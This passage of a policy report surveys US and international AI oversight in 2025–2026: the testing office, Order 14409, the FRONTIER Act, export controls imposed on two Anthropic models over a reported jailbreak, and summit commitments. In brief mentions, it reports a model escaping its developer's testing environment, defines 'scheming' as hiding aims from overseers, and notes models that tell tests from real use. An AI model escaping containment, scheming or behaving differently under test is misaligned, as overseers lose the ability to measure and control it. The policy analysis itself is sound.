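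The guidance is voluntary, though companies must still meet existing legal duties, such as the rules on reporting cyberattacks. The agencies ask companies to send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. California's SB 53 is binding, but it usually counts a loss of control only if somebody has been hurt. Together, the guidance and the law would give officials much better information if companies followed the guidance.

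They may have some reason to. The National Law Review article predicts that courts will use the ten practices to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance forms. It also wrongly calls the document the government's first advice on reducing the risks of AI agents. In spring 2026, American agencies and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had already issued advice on adopting agents securely (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). The agencies' October document is more specific about models that developers are still training or testing.

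In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the guidance is written for companies that lose control of an agent and neglects those the agent attacks. By his count, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026 affected an outside party. He sells security services, so he stands to gain if potential customers see themselves as victims. The agencies do ask developers to notify everyone affected, including firms whose systems an agent only passed through. But notice can come late when no law sets a deadline. He notes that OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days.

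NIST may split its main guide to incident response into one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The second part would cover harm that occurs without a security breach, which is closer to what officials in 2023 meant by safety.

### Continuity without independence

Brad Carson's claim in June 2025 that the office would continue its core mission has held up well for testing, where the office has done much more than its first new name suggested. Its agreements grew from two companies to five, its evaluators kept working on unreleased models, and Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026. The October guidance also restored some of the attention to autonomous action that had disappeared from the formal mandate.

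Paulo Carvao's worry about public accountability has also proved justified. The White House decided who could not lead the office, and the administration decided what it could not publish. US AISI never had legal independence, because it was part of a department whose head the president can fire. It lost a degree of freedom that earlier officials had allowed it but that no rule protected. CAISI is now asking companies to disclose their failures quickly while it withholds its own assessments.

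Little may have changed for developers, because the testers still find flaws and report them in private. Legislators and the public have lost more. A secret evaluation can improve a model before release, but voters can't use it to judge whether a company or a president was right to release it.

### Attempts to put the office into law

The main proposal to give CAISI a legal basis is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June 2026. The bill would write CAISI's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed the bill to authorise. Some members wanted more, but the same rules kept them from formally offering amendments. The $20 million would be at most about a quarter of the British institute's budget, as estimated from the published ratios.

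Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million and move the office out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The office would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. This would partly answer a question Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised with AP about what government testers are for if companies hire their own evaluators. But the draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. By July it had almost no chance of passing whole, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

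The smaller bill also calls for a study of whether the office should stay in NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and may not welcome findings that delay a product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, so moving the office there could solve the shortage of computing power, but it would probably also make the results harder for outsiders to see.

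A statute would make the office harder to abolish and might help it attract staff who want a job that outlasts one administration. It would not necessarily have kept Burns in the job or the assessments public. To protect the director, Congress would have to limit the reasons for which a president can remove them, which might raise constitutional objections. It would also have to set a deadline for publishing unclassified results if it wanted the assessments to stay public.

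## Testing and licensing before release in the United States

Writing the American testing office into law would not let it stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a licensing system could. Two senators proposed one in 2023, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither their proposal nor any of the milder ones that followed. But in June 2026, days after ruling out licences for new models in an executive order, the Trump administration used a different kind of licence to force two models off the market.

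### From licences to compulsory tests

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short outline of a framework in which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the outline at a Senate hearing a few days later. The senators never turned the licensing proposal into a bill.

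In late September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that released a model without complying, even as a free download, would be fined at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $365 million, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, so a court might have to set fines well above the minimum to deter the largest developers.

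The U.S. Senate text would require developers to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but not to pass them. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could apparently release a model that had helped testers design a weapon. The senators left that problem for later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

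The bill would have testers look for an unusually wide range of dangers: loss of control, "scheming" (in which a model hides its aims from its overseers), threats to infrastructure, use by foreign adversaries, and damage to civil liberties and economic competition. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would have to draw up options for government control, including nationalisation. That clause probably made the bill less appealing to Republicans who had found Biden's reporting duty excessive.

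Daniel Ho of Stanford University objected on more practical grounds that testing before release "is not enough" because some failures appear only in use. He wanted developers to report those failures too. The bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but not for a permanent system for reporting incidents.

The two best-known sponsors of compulsory oversight therefore still supported it after the change of policy in 2025. They asked for less than in 2023, though, and licensing became one of the options for the energy secretary to study.

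### Voluntary access under Order 14409

Trump's Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design the testing with other agencies. They were to write classified tests of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

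A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development qualified. The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which it could choose together with the government. These partners, such as power grid operators, would use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first.

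A test of ability avoids one weakness of Biden's compute threshold. But the ability threshold is classified, so companies have to ask whether a model meets it, whereas they could look up Biden's figure of 10^26 operations. The test also covers only hacking, so a model with expert knowledge of biological viruses but mediocre programming skills would fall outside the scheme.

The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The agencies also must do the work within existing budgets, and the details they collect about models could attract attackers.

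Trump also wrote in the order that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under that section, but not the powers that Congress has given them in other statutes. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

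On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about one. The jailbreak reportedly gave researchers access to the models' full hacking abilities, which include finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

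Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much less alarming account. The company believed that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given the company only verbal evidence and published nothing, so outsiders could not check either account.

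The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for this letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

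The department was applying both more broadly than it had before. It had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands, and Anthropic's customers use its models remotely. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had no such power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

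On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos again. A department spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security." On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

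Critics mainly object to the procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department had not said publicly what threat it was addressing, what Anthropic had to do about it, or whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out, a suspicion that published reasons might have dispelled.

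Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. If officials believed that anyone could get Fable to hack at an expert level, they could not wait for Congress to write a better law, and they had reason to keep the jailbreak secret. But they could have published the conditions for lifting the controls without describing the jailbreak.

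The episode also makes the June order look less voluntary. On 26 June another developer agreed to a government request to give its new models first to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. No statute required it to agree, but a competitor had just lost two products in one evening. The developer described the limited release as a short-term step while it and the government worked out a "repeatable process" for later releases.

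### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, eight days before the letter to Anthropic. The draft was 269 pages long and would have had to go through up to eight House committees, so they split it into smaller bills. They put the rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats.

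The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups, each with all the duties of the group before it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk plan; register; hire a yearly auditor; report risks from internal use |
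| Very large | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own risk plan. The verifier checks whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. "Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a developer that expects its model to cure cancer can justify a great deal of risk.

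A company that breaks its own plan or refuses to cooperate with its verifier can be liable for up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, but the company has to describe what it intends to do, and the verifier then tells it whether that is adequate. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

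The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh written finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

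Under these rules, Lutnick could not have stopped Fable because of a jailbreak alone. He would have needed a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. He would also have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, he probably could not have justified the order.

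The bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, however, the department relied on a different ground, the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary might argue that export controls remain available for that purpose. Congress would need to mention export controls explicitly to settle the question.

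The rules on incidents are stricter than California's. Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical incidents even if nobody has been hurt.

In exchange, states could no longer impose their own rules on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, which would displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. This would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft, which would have overridden for three years any state law on the development of AI models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that even the June draft spared laws on how companies use AI after release, such as rules for companion chatbots.

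The bill also has a technical weakness in that officials can raise its threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but cannot lower it. If more efficient training produced dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

### Shutdown orders and review by the NSA

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require the companies it covers to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems, and it would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system caused certain kinds of catastrophe. This would do much less than testing to prevent the first disaster. It would also do little about a model whose weights outsiders have already copied, because the developer can shut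 down only the computers it controls.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill came closest to the old idea of requiring permission before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to explain how they trained and tested the model and how they plan to release it.

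The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, including which models to cover.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He has a good case on clearances, since a tester may need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer about weapons. But the government's capacity is limited too. CAISI has a small budget, and the NSA would need specialists in biology and chemistry as well as computing.

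### The White House Accord

Between the two bills, Trump tried industry self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it.

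Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), but no court can enforce it. The companies accepted outside auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would also require, but the accord lacks the bill's fines and emergency orders. The accord may still help the bill, because a company that has publicly agreed to an auditor will find it awkward to tell Congress that auditors are unworkable.

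### A model ready on 1 March 2027

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. Training took more than 10^26 operations, and the model is highly capable at hacking.

Under Order 14409, the company may release the model the same day. If it joins the voluntary scheme and gives the government the full 30 days, its trusted partners get the model on 31 March, and the company decides when to release it to everyone else.

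If Congress had passed the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department's rules were in force, and the NSA received the model on 1 March, the first 30 days of review would end on 31 March. The agency could extend the review to as late as 30 April.

The deadline applies only to the government's review, which may end before the company is ready to release. If the NSA recommends stronger safeguards on 28 April and they take three weeks to build, the company will generally have to wait until 19 May.

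If the NSA has not finished by 30 April, the company may release the model anyway. American merger review works similarly, in that companies can complete a deal if the waiting period runs out and nobody has challenged it. A drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Gottheimer and Lawler's rule protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but the most complicated models, which take longest to test, are also the most likely to be released before testing is finished. If the 30 days began when the company first granted access, it could use up the time by supplying its records slowly.

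A company could avoid most of the wait by giving the NSA a nearly finished version in January. But if it then made substantial changes, it might have to start again.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release the model on 1 March if it published the required report at the same time. If the commerce secretary issued a provisional emergency order that day, the order would expire on 15 April. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July. The government would have to act to stop the release, whereas under the American AI Security Act the company would have to wait unless the government missed its deadline.

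### Which risks the security argument leaves out

The proposals differ almost as much in the risks they cover as in their power to stop a release.

| Measure | Can it stop a release? | Risks covered | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | Weapons, infrastructure, loss of control, civil liberties, competition | Energy Department and developer; Congress through yearly plans |
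| Order 14409 | No | Hacking | Agencies; developers where officials choose |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by emergency order | Weapons, cyberattack, autonomous crime, loss of control | Commerce Department; the public in redacted form |
| AI Kill Switch Act | It can shut systems down after harm | Certain catastrophes | Not a testing scheme |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, until the NSA finishes or runs out of time | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological weapons | NSA and developer |

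The FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act cover loss of control, but the NSA's review does not. The hacking skill of an agent that escaped from its developer's computers might still worry the NSA, but the reviewers would be looking at what the model can do for an attacker, with no instruction to check whether it obeys its operators. None of the security measures covers discrimination. Legislators who want developers to test for it have put that in a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act.

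The House Science Committee's votes on 25 June give little support to the usual argument for accepting these omissions, which is that security wins votes. The committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a legal basis, by 29 votes to 0, as Mondaq reports. But it also unanimously passed most of the other nine AI bills on its agenda, including one with little connection to security that would give researchers more computing power. Members may have agreed so easily because the bills imposed few requirements. A House Science Committee (2026) text on AI standards from the same month relies on voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate frontier systems.

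Support for the FRONTIER Act also suggests that compulsory rules can attract Republicans even when they cover more than weapons. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made a loss-of-control argument for it, citing an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Obernolte added that the bill would give developers clear rules and keep the United States in the lead. All the sponsors could also offer companies one national standard in place of several state ones.

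A security justification gives legislators an argument for government-mandated testing. If the danger is that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a legislator can plausibly say that only officials with security clearances should judge its answers, but the same argument makes it hard to let anyone else see their assessment.

### Delay, secrecy and established companies

Opponents of compulsory review worry first about delay. Two months is a long time for a company whose rivals release new models several times a year, and a review after every substantial modification could discourage the company from fixing problems. Anthropic warned in June that government recalls of models over every narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier developer.

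Deadlines address part of this, and officials can test a model while its developer is still testing it. A short wait is also less disruptive than what happened in June, when customers lost a product they were already using. But earlier testing would not necessarily have prevented that. Anthropic says the US government had helped it test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a flaw had to be to justify withdrawal, so the government could take part in the tests and still withdraw the model afterwards. A review law would need such a standard as well as a timetable.

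Secrecy is harder to defend in the NSA's case than in the Commerce Department's under the FRONTIER Act. Officials can disclose what they decided without revealing companies' trade secrets or explaining exactly how a model broke into a network, which would help criminals. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to publish their verifier's report within 30 days, with a reason for each redaction. The full reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the public would at least learn that a verifier had found a weakness.

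JD Vance's suspicion that safety rules protect large companies also applies here. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the FRONTIER Act against this charge by saying that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. The spending thresholds for audits and verification support his claim. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but it would already have spent tens of millions of dollars on the training run.

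The voluntary scheme may do more for established companies than the compulsory scheme. Under Order 14409, officials help choose which firms get a powerful model early. A large bank or security company gains an advantage if it can repair its systems or build a product weeks before its competitors, while a small firm may not know whom to ask for access. The order addresses part of this problem by listing rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help with cybersecurity. Published criteria for choosing partners would address more of it.

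### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law by early December.

- The Risk Evaluation Act had not advanced far enough for Crowell & Moring to list it among the frontier-safety proposals for the next Congress.
- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.
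- The American AI Security Act was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, less than a month after its introduction.
- The AI Kill Switch Act was a bill that Lieu planned to promote in the next Congress.

Order 14409 and the White House Accord remained in place, and neither obliges a developer to submit a model.

Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and need reintroducing. Democrats will then control both chambers. The Democrats will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and has promised federal safety requirements with independent checks. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to run a process for testing and verifying models. Trump can veto any bill they pass.

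Compulsory oversight has more sponsors than it had in 2023, including several Republicans, but they have not yet won a floor vote. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley could not turn the general licence they outlined into a bill. The closest proposal to it is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would stop advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it, which is a much more drastic demand than a licence.

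## Summits, the institute network and proposed international bodies

None of the bills before Congress would give American officials a say over a model that a company trains in Beijing or Paris. In 2023 and 2024, governments tried to address this through summits and a network of testing institutes, with the United States behind much of the work. Most of these arrangements continued after 2025 with less American help, but governments dropped their most ambitious plan, which was to agree on how much risk is too much. In 2026, the Trump administration returned to the subject in bilateral talks with China.

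### What Bletchley and Seoul promised

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments mainly agreed on which AI risks to worry about, and set no limits on what developers could build. The signatories, including the United States and China, wrote that frontier AI poses particular dangers, including misuse, control problems and cyberattacks. They also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series the same governments commissioned.

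At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they intended to work with companies to define thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They gave two examples of abilities that might cross such a threshold, which were giving real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready to discuss at the Paris summit. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement.

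A shared threshold lets a developer and a government know in advance which test result requires action. Otherwise, a company whose model does worryingly well on a biology test decides for itself, with a release date approaching, whether the result is serious enough to act on.

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The group included American, European, Korean and Emirati firms, as well as China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

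| Promise | Who made it | What existed after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| A shared scientific report | Governments at Bletchley | First full edition, January 2025 |
| Cooperation between safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU at Seoul | The Network, founded in November 2024 |
| Proposals for severe-risk thresholds by the Paris summit | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU at Seoul | No agreed thresholds |
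| Safety frameworks by the Paris summit | Sixteen companies at Seoul | Frameworks from about ten of them |

Several of the companies published in the last ten days before the deadline. xAI published a draft on the summit's first day and promised a final version within three months, but the final version took about six. Mistral, the best-known AI developer in the host country, had published nothing.

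Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The figure includes revisions and isn't limited to the original sixteen, so it can't show how many kept their word, but companies clearly went on writing frameworks after governments lost interest in the subject. In California, SB 53 made the practice a legal duty for large developers. This lends some support to the view that the summits' voluntary promises might one day become law, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies before Seoul, and California's legislators could have copied those without any summit.

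The lack of government thresholds has become a bigger problem since 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies decided for themselves which safeguards were enough. The same researchers warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability before release. Governments would therefore find a threshold harder to apply today than the ministers in Seoul probably expected.

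### Paris and New Delhi

France had planned a broad agenda for the Paris summit before Trump won the 2024 election, so his return to office cannot explain the shift in focus. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Stanford political scientist Rob Reich gives three other causes: France wanted to prove that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies, supporters of openly released models had gained influence, and DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had turned attention to competition between countries. Before the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment, most of it for data centres.

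Sixty states and territories signed the Paris summit's closing statement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, an analysis by lawyers, two of whom attended. The signatories included China, Australia, Brazil, South Korea, South Africa and the EU. The statement listed innovation and deployment first among their priorities, which also included accessibility, sustainability, safety and security. The signatories promised to coordinate international governance better but did not define the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted.

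Lawyers at Pinsent Masons could not identify a precise American reason for refusing to sign, though they noted that parts of the text conflicted with the new administration's policy. Britain cited concerns about global governance and national security, and a government spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US." The lawyers suspected that trade mattered too, because the Labour government was trying to repair relations with the EU while hoping to gain from Trump's changes to trade policy. They warned that the refusal could damage Britain's position as a leader on AI safety. The damage was limited, since Britain went on to coordinate the Network and supply staff for the *International AI Safety Report*.

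India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts focused on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. This time the United States and Britain joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the declaration. It was easy to endorse because its initiatives were voluntary and it set no thresholds for severe risk. During the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated that his government rejected global governance of AI.

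Leading developers made new promises in New Delhi to share aggregated statistics on how people use their products and to improve their tests in languages other than English. Both are useful, the second particularly in a country with as many languages as India, but neither continues the work on intolerable risk.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report shortly before India hosted the summit. He highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a particular precaution if a test reveals a particular ability. The summit's participants agreed on neither. The ministers' proposal for thresholds has stalled because the governments that announced it let the Paris deadline pass and neither France nor India took over the work. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

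### The Network under two names

The institutes had a more modest task than the ministers and made more progress on it. In its mission statement of 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in San Francisco about two weeks after Trump's election victory, and US AISI became the network's first chair.

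The members planned research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practices for testing them, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at every level of development. They wanted to "advance AI safety" and "minimize harm". They qualified each of the four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which gave them room to back out.

Members of the institute network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), gives the purpose as a shared scientific understanding of how to measure the capabilities of advanced AI. British ministers wanted this because people who trust the technology are more likely to adopt it, and they expected adoption to bring jobs and business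 growth. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the announcement, except in the Network's old name.

One government's press release is weaker evidence than a mission statement from ten members, and the release's writers had obvious reasons to stress jobs. The change in leadership is easier to interpret. Britain became the Network's coordinator, and the United States remained a member but no longer had the leading role it had held in San Francisco.

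The members have since done more substantial work than the announcement suggested. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first document on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. It covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and find errors.

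These details determine whether two governments can use each other's findings. If British testers give a model ten attempts at a hacking task and the tools a professional would use, and Japanese testers give it one attempt and no tools, the British may find a dangerous ability that the Japanese miss. Evaluators call trying to get the best performance from a model "elicitation". Governments cannot share a risk threshold until their testers elicit and score abilities in much the same way, so the Network has been working on a part of the Seoul plan that ministers would need if they ever returned to it.

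Three members also published papers on unsettled questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product, including its tools and users, rather than only the model inside it, as most tests do. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or computing power to start by asking which decision their results could change. Canada's argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. Canada's call for disclosure contrasted with US policy. A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had stopped CAISI, another member of the Network, from publishing its assessments of models.

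American officials still influenced the shared work. The members based their document on earlier guidance, most notably the NIST publication AI 800-2. They plan to work on AI agents next.

The Network began under American leadership, and its members continued their technical cooperation after that leadership ended, as some had expected. It has never had power over developers. Its stated purpose is now narrower, and its new name drops the word "safety", as others had feared.

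### Why the International AI Safety Report continued

The *International AI Safety Report* kept its name, its subject and its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. Staff from UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, run the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

Governments can endorse the report without accepting any new duty, because its writers have full control over the content and summarise evidence without recommending policies. British sponsorship also meant it did not depend on Washington. In his foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended the report partly as a way to build trust and speed up AI adoption, which suited the politics of 2026.

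The American government appears to have reduced its involvement. The advisory panel for the 2026 edition has nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The printed list does not include the United States, although an American official sat on the panel for the May 2024 interim report. The loss was more political than scientific, because American researchers still helped write the new edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

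Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept chapters on loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The British and American institutes made a similar cut for political reasons, but Bengio said his team narrowed the report because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and because a new United Nations panel would cover broader concerns.

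### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled the details of that panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. They do not study military uses. The Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings and their own policies. It chose Geneva for the first meeting, in July 2026, and New York for the second, in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or give a government orders.

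The Assembly adopted this plan without a vote, but the Trump administration soon voiced its opposition. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate.

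Trump objected to UN control of AI but was willing to use AI to enforce other agreements. In his speech to the General Assembly that same week in September, he offered to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1970s treaty with no inspectors, using an AI system to check compliance.

The vote shows that American opposition matters little when a body needs only a majority and a small budget. It may matter more once the panel starts work, because a few American companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models and the panel cannot compel them to share it.

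China has taken the opposite position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports. China risks little by saying this while the United States blocks any UN body with real powers, so the statement is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept if such a body were possible.

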